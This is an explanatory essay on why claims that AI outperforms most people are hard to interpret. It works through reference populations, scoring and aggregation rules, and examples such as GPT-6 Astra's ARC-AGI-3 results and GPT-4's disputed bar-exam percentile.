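# Claims that AI outperforms most people on average, and why they are hard to interpret

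## The parts of a claim that AI outperforms people

"AI will outperform most people on average" is a forecast that compares artificial intelligence (AI) with people. Company executives and journalists make many statements like it, some about future systems and some about systems already on the market. Each is an aggregate human-comparison claim, meaning a statement that AI does better than some group of people over many tasks taken together. Such claims are hard to check, but they appeal to readers because everyone has a rough idea of what people can do and few know what a score on an AI test means.

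Two well-informed readers could agree about what AI systems can do and still disagree about whether the forecast that AI will outperform most people has come true. The first reader has in mind the desk work that people bring to a chatbot, such as translating a letter, explaining a tax form or repairing a spreadsheet formula, and compares the AI with a randomly chosen adult working without help. The AI will probably do better (most adults cannot translate the letter at all), so this reader thinks the forecast has already come true. The second reader thinks it hasn't, because she counts everything people do in a working week, including fitting a boiler and remembering what a client wanted last spring, and compares the AI with people who do those things for a living.

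Much of the argument about how AI compares with people is framed as an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human ability. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model named GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Huang offered no definition, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such declarations muddy the debate when nobody has first settled what the term means. Marcus also thought Astra fell short of the conventional definitions, although all three men could read the same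 published test results.

### Five things to fix

An aggregate human-comparison claim gets a definite meaning once its author has fixed five things:

- The task set: which tasks count, and how much weight each one gets.
- The reference population: the group of people whose performance serves as the comparison.
- The conditions: how much time, preparation and money the AI and the people each have, and which tools.
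- The scoring rule: what counts as doing better on a single task, whether that means fewer errors, a higher mark from a judge or a lower bill.
- The aggregation rule: the procedure that turns many scores, over tasks and people, into one verdict.

The words "on average" describe the aggregation rule, but they are ambiguous because one can average over the tasks first or over the people first.

The two readers above disagreed about the task set and the reference population. The other three items can matter just as much, as Astra's most disputed result shows. That result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the test puts an AI system into a game-like environment it has never encountered, gives it no instructions,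 and checks whether it can work out the rules and reach the goal.

The first part of a claim to check is the conditions of the test. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two scores for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each from a different harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. The second is arguably the fairer comparison with a person, since people remember what they tried a minute ago. The Standard harness seems clearly better for comparing models, and comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how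 press coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had run on the Standard harness and its score is comparable only to Astra's 62.7%.

The comparison with people on this test uses a human baseline, the score of a sample of people on a test that AI systems also take. ARC Prize counts the actions that the median tested person needed to finish a level. Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, which a statement on OpenAI's launch page describes as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This result depends on a scoring rule that counts actions. A rule that counted money would change the comparison, since the two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000.

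News reports also sometimes distort human baselines. R&D World reported that human testing had found every environment solvable, while Business Standard wrote that human testers solve essentially all of them. The first statement could be true even if a typical person fails many of the environments, but the second sounds as if a typical person solves nearly all of them.

A claim also depends on how results are aggregated. "Fewer actions on 96% of levels" counts how often the AI wins but doesn't measure by how much. Suppose the median person needs 50 actions on each of 100 levels, or 5,000 in all. An AI system that needs 45 actions on 96 of the levels and 1,000 on each of the other four wins 96% of the time, yet it uses 8,320 actions in total, two-thirds more than the person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra also took 51.7% fewer actions per level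 on average, so it does not have this problem, but a reader could not tell that from the 96% alone.

A result's percentile is the percentage of a stated group that scores below it, so a percentile means very little unless the group is named. Suppose an AI system gets 70 marks out of 100 on an accounting test. If 190 of 200 randomly chosen adults score below 70, the system is at the 95th percentile of adults. If only 60 of 200 working accountants score below 70, the same score puts the system at the 30th percentile of accountants.

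An AI has an uneven profile when it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find easier. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which thirty-three authors adapted the test batteries psychologists use on people and gave them to AI systems of the time. The systems did well on tasks that drew on dense knowledge but had critical deficits in storing long-term memories. This unevenness makes the verdict depend on which tasks are chosen. If an AI stood at the same percentile on every task, any selection of tasks would give the same verdict.

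Raw benchmark scores alone cannot show that a model outperforms people at some tasks but not others. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These scores don't establish that Astra beats people at mathematics and loses to them at office work without the scores of a stated group of people on both tests.

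### Two claims in their authors' words

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, made the other claim in an interview at Davos on 21 January 2025 (the date is inferred from Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*). He first spoke of AI systems being "better than humans at almost everything", then, as Windows Central quotes him, narrowed this to "Better than almost all humans at almost everything." He added that they would eventually be "better than all humans at everything, even robotics". He did not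 know whether the first stage would come by 2027, but he did not expect it to take much longer.

| | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Amodei at Davos, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Paid work. Open: whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and in which year's economy | "Almost everything". Robotics comes later, so physical work is probably among the exceptions |
| Reference population | "Humans". Open: the average worker in a job, or the best | "Almost all humans". Open: whether the exceptions are the same people on every task |
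| Conditions | "Highly autonomous". Open: how much supervision, and at what cost | Open |
| Scoring rule | "Outperform". Open: in quality, speed or price | "Better". Open in the same way |
| Aggregation rule | A majority of the work. Open: how large the lead on each part must be | Two uses of "almost", neither with a number |

Some of these gaps are larger than they look. The set of tasks covered by the Charter's definition changes with the economy. When AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work may stop being economically valuable, and the definition doesn't specify whether it would still count. Amodei's phrase allows for exceptions, which could add up. If each of hundreds of tasks has its own 2% of people who still outperform AI, a large part of the population could be an exception at something.

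Amodei (2026) is far more exact in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay, than in the Davos wording. He defines "powerful AI" as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He also specifies conditions. The model has every interface available to a person working virtually, carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. However, there is no Nobel Prize in programming, mathematics or engineering, so the reader has to imagine the comparison person for three of the five fields.

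The same essay also uses looser wordings. Amodei writes that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential trend continues, which he says is not certain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted another passage, about jobs, in which he thinks there may be AI "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years". A Nobel laureate, humans and everyone are three different reference populations. The definition presumably governs the two looser phrases, so they need not contradict it, but they suit a headline better.

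OpenAI, by contrast, has moved from a loose definition of AGI towards having none. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but omits the Charter's definition of AGI. At the Astra launch, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### How much the vagueness matters

In a June 2026 preprint, Aguilera Briones tries to grade definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent, competent judges agree on whether a system qualifies. He sorts current definitions into five families by what they count as achieving AGI, then rates one example from each family as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time.

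He rates performance superiority lowest of the five families. It defines AGI as whatever matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and it gets a partial for usable tests and a low on the other four criteria. He argues that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. His notes on testing add that the definition lacks a success condition and an aggregation rule, which completes the same five items listed above. The decisive weakness, in his view, is that "human" is undefined, so whoever makes the claim can pick a convenient group after seeing the results. The claimant also picks the tasks, and a verdict is only as general as the tasks it is based on. The Charter's definition, which he places in a separate economic family, gets a partial on all five criteria. It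 at least names a comparison class, the human worker in an occupation.

He then considers a stronger claim, that the systems of 2023–2025 already were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim can hold under a performance definition of AGI, if one accepts the selection of tasks. The same systems don't meet the psychometric definition from the thirty-three-author study, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

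These grades are tentative because the paper's single author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the marking, and he says nobody has yet tested whether other judges would give the same marks. The lowest grade, for performance superiority, has another weakness. He marked published texts for the other four families, but for this one he marked a composite he had assembled from recurring formulations, which loses marks because it doesn't specify "human". So the grades don't show that every performance claim is weak. "Better than 90% of last year's candidates on this exam, in the same three hours, without internet access" should do well on testability and on the standard of comparison, though it would still score low on breadth. His evidence on AI systems is also from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results have overtaken part of it. The underlying point still holds fairly well, since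 ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" even though Astra had all but completed ARC Prize's own benchmark in one of the two runs.

Defenders of loose claims can fairly reply that a vague statement can still convey a direction of change. If an AI system improves on every task while people's performance stays the same, its percentile cannot fall in any reference population, and no sensible way of weighting the tasks will make it look worse. In that case, the five gaps do not obscure the direction of change. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, for instance, the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40. Both changes are improvements, whichever people the systems are compared with. Aguilera Briones similarly notes that a definition meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can be vaguer than one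 meant to settle disputes.

The reply seems right, but it has two limits. It holds only if AI improves on all tasks, because if a new system gains on some and slips on others, whether it is better on average depends again on how the tasks are weighted. The reply also doesn't establish when AI will pass "most people". Both readers of the opening sentence could agree that AI is improving quickly and still differ by many years on that date, which is what anyone planning around the forecast wants to know.

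The financial terms of a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on a crossing point of this sort. According to Aguilera Briones, the two companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, which OpenAI would declare and an independent panel of experts would verify. In April 2026 they amended the deal again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of any technological milestone. The reason for the change is not in the public documents.

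## "Most people, on average": the order of averaging

The forecast "AI will outperform most people on average" summarises over both people ("most") and tasks ("on average"). One can average each person's scores across all the tasks and then count the people who score below the AI, or count the people who score below it on each task and then summarise the results across tasks. If both steps were averages, the order wouldn't matter, because in any table of numbers the average of the row averages equals the average of the column averages. But "most" is a count, so the two orders can lead to opposite conclusions.

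### Five readings

Write h(i, j) for the score of person i on task j, and a(j) for the AI's score on task j. To keep things simple, every task has the same weight and the number of people is odd, so beating the median person on a task is the same as beating more than half of the people on it. The forecast could then mean any of the following:

- Average score: the average of a(j) over all tasks is higher than the average of h(i, j) over all tasks, for more than half of the people i.
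- Most tasks: on more than half of the tasks, a(j) is higher than the median person's score.
- Every task: on every task, a(j) is higher than h(i, j) for more than half of the people, who may be different people each time.
- Same majority: there is one group, containing more than half of the people, whose members all score below a(j) on every task.
- Specialty: for every person i, a(j) is higher than h(i, j) on the task j that this person does for a living.

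An AI that satisfies the same-majority reading also satisfies three of the others. If it beats the same majority of people on every task, it beats more than half of the people on each task, and it beats those people's averages, however one weights the tasks. The every-task reading in turn implies the most-tasks reading. No other implication holds between any two of the five readings, as the six cases below prove. Each case has three people and three tasks, with one person working at each task unless otherwise noted in the row.

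| People's scores | AI's scores | Average score | Most tasks | Every task | Same majority | Specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 40, 40), (40, 100, 40), (40, 40, 100) | (50, 50, 50) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| (50, 50, 50) for all three | (100, 100, 10) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| (50, 50, 50) for all three | (100, 40, 40) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| (50, 50, 50) for all three | (60, 60, 10) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
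| (40, 40, 40) for two, (90, 90, 90) for one | (50, 50, 50) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (60, 50, 50) for all three, who all work at the first task | (70, 10, 10) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, each person specializes in one task. On each task, the AI scores 50, two people score 40 and the specialist scores 100, so the AI beats most people on every task. Yet each person averages (100 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 60, which is more than the AI's 50, and scores twice as much as the AI in their own specialty. The AI can beat most people on every task and still have a lower average than everyone because a different pair of people makes up the majority each time.

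In the second row, the AI averages 70 and the people average 50, so it outperforms everyone on average. But all three people beat it on the third task, so anyone whose work included that task would still need a person for it.

### The average person and the workforce

The 60 in the first row is the average score the three people would get if tasks were assigned to them at random. None of them scores 60 on any task. In practice, each person works only in their own trade and scores 100 there, so a customer who moved all the work to the AI would get half the quality.

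The gap between the average person and the workforce grows with the number of trades, because each person's average falls while every trade still has a specialist who scores 100. With n trades, a person who scores 100 at one and 40 at the rest averages 40 + 60/n, or about 48.6 with seven trades. An AI that scores 50 at everything beats all seven people on average and six of the seven on each task, but it is still half as good as the person who does each job for a living.

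The specialty reading can be very demanding. If the best person at each task does it for a living, an AI that beats everyone at their own specialty must beat the best person at each task, and therefore everyone at everything. The last row of the table is an exception only because nobody there works at the second or third task.

Comparisons with professionals at their own work come closer to the specialty reading than comparisons with the public do, but they often use only the average professional as the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that the evaluation company Vals AI compared several legal AI applications and ChatGPT with lawyers on legal research. The lawyers could use digital search tools, and all the AI applications beat the average lawyer. This result is much more relevant to legal work than a win over randomly chosen adults would be, but it doesn't show how many of the lawyers still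 did better than the AI, which a client choosing a particular lawyer would want to know.

### Are the examples contrived?

Specialists with scores like (100, 40, 40) are unrealistic in one respect. Across the three of them, the correlation between any two tasks is −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs of tasks can share. Real abilities mostly correlate positively, so people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Positive correlation brings the readings closer together, but more slowly than one might expect.

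For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on all ten, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each. It describes a system above the sample median on every faculty as able to "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is correct for each faculty taken separately, but it doesn't imply that the system matches the same half of the sample on all ten, though it is easy to read that way.

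How far the two claims differ depends on how strongly scores on different faculties are correlated. Suppose scores on each faculty follow a bell curve, every pair of faculties has the same correlation ρ, and the system sits just above the median on each one. The system then beats people on every faculty if they score below the median on all of them. *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020), a mathematics paper unrelated to AI, gives formulas for the share of people who do. For three faculties, the share is 1/8 + 3·arcsin(ρ)/(4π). For more than three, it is an integral, which the last column below evaluates for ten.

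| Correlation between tasks | People below the median on all 3 tasks | People below the median on all 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the row for a correlation of 0.5, each score can be treated as the sum of a general component, which the person carries from task to task, and an equally variable component specific to the task. A person falls below the median on all ten tasks only if their general deficit exceeds each of ten task-specific advantages. The deficit and the ten advantages are eleven similar draws, so the chance that the deficit is the largest is 1 in 11.

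So for a system just above the median, the every-task and same-majority readings coincide only at a correlation of 1, when everyone holds the same rank on every task. The problem is much smaller at higher percentiles. If a system beats 99% of people on each of ten faculties, at most 1% can beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one, whatever the correlation. Burnell and colleagues' claim that such a system can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole space therefore holds up fairly well. By the same arithmetic, a system that beats more than 95% of people on each of the ten faculties must beat the same majority on all of them.

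Every specialist's average exceeds the AI's because the scores are lopsided, not because the correlation between tasks is low. On each task, one person is very good and the rest are poor, so the median is 40 and the mean is 60. Under the bell-curve assumptions, an AI above the median on each task is always above the median person's average too. Scores for fitting boilers or translating Hungarian are probably lopsided like the specialists', with most adults near the bottom and a few far above them, while scores on a memory test given to the general public are probably closer to a bell curve. The example is therefore a poor model of mental testing but a reasonable one of skilled trades, the subject of many forecasts about jobs.

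Even a perfect correlation among people wouldn't make all the readings agree. The three people with (50, 50, 50) are identical, but the AI with (100, 100, 10) still beats them on average and loses on the third task, because its own scores are uneven. The first four readings are sure to agree if people rank in the same order on every task and the AI holds the same place in that order on every task. Anyone ranked below the AI then loses to it on each task, on average and at their own specialty, and anyone ranked above it beats it in all three comparisons. The specialty reading can still differ, because it requires the AI to beat every person and not just most of them. In the fifth row of the table, the AI ranks above two people and below the third, so it passes the first four readings and fails the specialty reading.

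### One person or a group

"People" can also mean people who work together or whose answers are combined. If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time (the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%). An AI that is right 80% of the time is therefore more accurate than each of the five but less accurate than their majority vote.

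The group's advantage depends on its members making errors independently. If all five have read the same mistaken article and get the same questions wrong, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them. On questions hard enough that each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 32%.

Benchmark designers have mixed individual and pooled human baselines. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English comprehension on which AI systems had overtaken the human baseline. On most of the ten, the human score is a majority vote among several annotators. On one, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it is the average of individual scores. The five leading systems all scored below the average individual on that test, with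 at most 77.7% against 80%. On another test, the top system beat a panel of five annotators by 96.0% to 93.6%. An overall "human" score that averages both kinds of baseline describes neither an individual nor a group. SQuAD, a reading test, changed its method between versions, from one worker's answer to a majority vote.

Other baselines count a task as solvable by humans if anyone solved it, which is more generous to people than a vote. Pooling people this way hardly matters when each person solves nearly everything. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on a set from the first version and together solved all of it. Pooling matters far more for the second version, where each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that individuals succeeded in 62% of their attempts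 during testing, though many of the puzzles they tried were left out of the final set.

*H-ARC* (2024) applies a similar rule to the original puzzles and finds that 98.8% of them were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each. That figure alone gives little idea of how good a typical person is. If each person had a 36% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others, all ten would miss it with probability 0.64^10, or about 1.2%, so the group would also reach 98.8%. The rule suits the paper's purpose, which was to show that people can in principle solve these puzzles, but it would be the wrong baseline for a claim about most people.

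In 2026 forecasting contests, AI's performance relative to people varied with who the people were and whether their forecasts were pooled. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and that people came third and fourth. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. Ranked individually, four of the professionals beat every bot. As a team, the ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The entrants and questions differed between the contests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, pooling evidently doesn't always favour people, since bots can pool their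 answers too. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The difference between individuals and groups is relevant to an old doubt about whether language models, which learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, can outperform those people. Tom Cunningham's blog post *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), written while he was at the Integrity Institute, uses a formal model to argue that they can. It also separates four standards that "superhuman" might refer to. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly criticizes the word as ambiguous, since it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any person, or all of humanity together.

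Cunningham's standards compare squared errors. Suppose two people estimate a length of 50 metres, and one guesses 40 and the other 60. An AI meets the weak standard if its squared error is no larger than the average person's, which is 100 here. It meets the medium standard if its squared error is no larger than that of the averaged answer, which is 0 here because the guesses average 50. The strong standard uses the person with the lowest error over all questions, and the super-strong standard uses whoever came closest on each question. Both of these squared errors are 100 in this example.

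Cunningham points out that neither the medium nor the strong standard is always harder to meet. The same is true of the medium and super-strong standards, despite the latter's name. For example, an AI that guesses 55 has a squared error of 25, so it beats the closer guess on every question but still loses to the average of the two guesses.

He derives five ways in which an imitator can do better than its sources, the simplest of which is to average out their noise. On any question, people's average squared error equals the squared error of their averaged answer plus the variance of their answers (in the example, 100 = 0 + 100). An AI that always gives the averaged answer avoids the variance, so it easily meets the weak standard, but it can only match the averaged answer because that is the answer it gives.

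Experiments support the mechanism. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models on chess games by players below a chosen rating and found that a model could surpass the highest-rated of them when it nearly always played its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a set of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of them. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly after training on the experts' writing. A yes-or-no vote among such experts would fail, but here their false beliefs all differed, so the correct answer was still the most common one. The same paper warns that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes the vote fail.

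The second mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about bugs will imitate an entomologist. If the three specialists above each wrote about their own trade, a perfect imitator of their writing would score (100, 100, 100). It would average 100, compared with 60 for each specialist, but would only equal each of them at their own specialty. This is perhaps the most natural way for AI to outperform most people on average without beating experts. The mechanism fails when people write outside their expertise. Cunningham conjectures that if everyone wrote about everything, the imitator would learn a blend of expert and amateur beliefs and do worse than each expert in that expert's own field.

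A third mechanism, interpolation, produces answers that no single person has. In Cunningham's model, a question is a list of features, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a hidden weight. Suppose the weights are 10, 3 and 2, and two people have both seen that (1, 1, 1) gives 15. One has also seen that (1, −1, 1) gives 9, and can work out that the middle weight is 3. The other has also seen that (1, 1, −1) gives 11, and can work out that the last weight is 2. Neither can answer (1, −1, −1) with certainty, but an AI that reads what both wrote down can recover all three weights and give the right answer, 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. If each person records only some of what they have seen, this advantage can disappear, and an AI that imitates one such person does worse than that person on new questions.

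The last two mechanisms are priors and tacit knowledge. An AI with different prior assumptions might find a cycle in astronomers' records that the astronomers missed. Tacit knowledge lets people recognise good work that they can't produce, and an AI that learns to predict their judgements can search for work they would rate highly. Cunningham cites a system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded.

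In his account, reducing noise and combining specialists can satisfy the weak, medium and strong standards, while the super-strong standard requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The model covers only imitation, so it doesn't limit what systems can achieve if they also learn from winning games or from other feedback that doesn't depend on human answers. By 2023 he had found no clear case of a system meeting the super-strong standard. Many benchmarks could not have revealed one, because their answer keys come from people. Where the key is a majority vote of human raters, an AI that correctly disagreed with the majority would lose marks.

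## The reference population: test-takers, crowd workers, experts or everyone

Every reading of "most people, on average" depends on which people are counted. The best-documented case is an exam result from 2023. As a critic changed the comparison group, the same score fell from about the 90th percentile to the 45th.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test most US states set for new lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI put the previous model, GPT-3.5, near the bottom 10%. The gain of 80 percentile points was twice the gain on the law school admission test. OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative.

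Two law professors and two colleagues from a legal AI company gave GPT-4 the bar exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 297 points out of 400 (OpenAI's own figure is 298). Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer writing exercises, such as drafting a memo from a supplied case file. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 passed everywhere by at least 24 points.

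The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so GPT-4's percentile is an estimate. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace how it was made and found that OpenAI's technical report cites score distributions for other exams but not for this one. A footnote in a draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies it as the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

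The bar exam takes place in July and February, and most February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July chart, and Illinois now requires 266 to pass. The February test takers in OpenAI's comparison were therefore an unusually weak group.

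Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups. For July candidates, he used the Illinois July chart. That group includes repeaters (about 23% nationally), so he also estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone. Nobody publishes their distribution, so he assumed a bell curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the organisers scale the essays to match, which gives an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. Finally, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers.

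| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On Martínez's curve, 31% of first-time candidates fail by scoring below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. So another 31% pass but score below GPT-4. Since 69% pass, GPT-4's percentile among those who pass is 31/69, or 45%. His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the result of the same calculation for a score of 300, so he seems to have used a rounded score there.

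The 45th percentile isn't very precise. Sloan's March 2023 Reuters report on GPT-4's result gave a first-time pass rate of 78%. If 22% of first-time candidates fail and 62% score below GPT-4, then GPT-4 outscored 40 of every 78 who passed, which puts it at about the 51st percentile of that group. It is safer to say that GPT-4 did about as well as a typical person who passed.

The estimate that GPT-4's essays rank at the 15th percentile among people who passed is probably too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135, half the pass mark, which left the 69% of candidates with the best essays. But candidates pass on their total score, so some pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. The people who really pass are therefore a somewhat different 69%, whose essays are weaker on average, and GPT-4's percentile among them is higher. Martínez accepts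 that his assumption is unrealistic but expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to offset each other. That seems wrong, because the same problem makes his multiple-choice percentile too low as well.

Another problem is that the marking may have pushed GPT-4's essay score up. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the essays themselves by comparing them with sample answers that state bars had published as good. Official graders use a detailed rubric, train on it, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays before they start. Katz and colleagues say that they couldn't replicate this process, but that they marked conservatively and showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same scores or higher ones. Their main conclusion is safe, since GPT-4 could lose more than 20 points and still pass, but its percentile is more sensitive to the marking. Martínez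 calculates that nine points fewer on the essays would move GPT-4's essay score from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th, because so many people score close to the average.

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, the model answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, close to the original 75.7%. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when his prompt only asked for an answer and rose to 79.5% when it included worked examples. Among people who passed, those two scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles. So a percentile is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers asked the questions, even when the comparison group is clear.

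Katz and Bommarito rejected the recalculation when Martínez's paper first appeared as a preprint. They told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and that it was conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which anecdotally set law students back. Both points could mean that GPT-4 deserved a somewhat higher percentile than its score suggests, but neither is a reason to compare it with February candidates, since the July chart also predates the pandemic. They promised to correct misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Its main text compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and with the average candidate's 68% on multiple choice, and gives no percentile for the whole exam.

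GPT-4 still looks like a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which was released a few months earlier. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. But he objects to the percentile because people might rely on it when deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with legal work. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he says that first-time candidates are the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. This seems right, although a bar exam tests only part of what lawyers do.

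### From exam-takers to the whole population

The calculation for people who passed also works in reverse, converting a percentile in a selected group to one in the larger population. Suppose everyone outside the group, a fraction f of the population, would score below everyone in it. With percentiles written as fractions, an AI at percentile P of the group is then at percentile f + (1 − f) × P of the population. If exam-takers are the top 10% of the population on some skill, f is 0.9, and the median exam-taker is at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, the 95th percentile of the population.

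The next table applies the formula to the bar exam percentiles. The population shares are made up for illustration, though the real share of adults who have taken a bar exam is certainly small.

| Percentile among exam-takers | If exam-takers are the top 10% | If exam-takers are the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90th (OpenAI's claim for GPT-4) | 99th | 99.9th |
| 62nd (GPT-4 among first-time candidates) | 96.2nd | 99.6th |
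| 50th | 95th | 99.5th |
| 2nd (GPT-3.5 among first-time candidates) | 90.2nd | 99.02nd |

If the comparison is with all adults, the disputed estimates of GPT-4's rank differ by a few percentile points at most. Even GPT-3.5, which failed the exam by about 50 points, would outperform at least 90% of people at law. An AI can therefore outperform most people on a specialist exam and still do the specialist's job very badly.

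The formula relies heavily on the assumption that everyone outside the selected group would score lower. People take exams to get a job or a qualification, and many who could do well never take them. For the bar exam, these would include many lawyers trained abroad. Suppose exam-takers are 10% of the population and the AI matches their median, but 5% of everyone else would also beat it. The AI then outscores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the population, rather than the 95% the formula gives. When the selected group is small, the result depends mostly on people who have never taken the test, and there is usually no data on them.

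### People who never studied the subject

Testing people on a subject they never studied may seem unfair. The typical bar candidate has had at least seven years of education after secondary school, and most also pay for a preparation course. A randomly chosen adult who loses to GPT-4 on contract law might have beaten it after three years of law school. A fair test of whether AI can think as well as people can would use people with roughly the same preparation.

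However, it isn't clear what would count as the same preparation. GPT-4 was trained on far more legal text than any student reads. OpenAI checked for Katz and colleagues that the exam questions weren't in the training data, but Martínez argues that a model that has absorbed so much text is effectively taking a closed-book exam with the book open. Researchers could let the human candidates bring their books, or give untrained adults a law library and a week. Each change would produce a different human score, and neither is clearly the right one to use.

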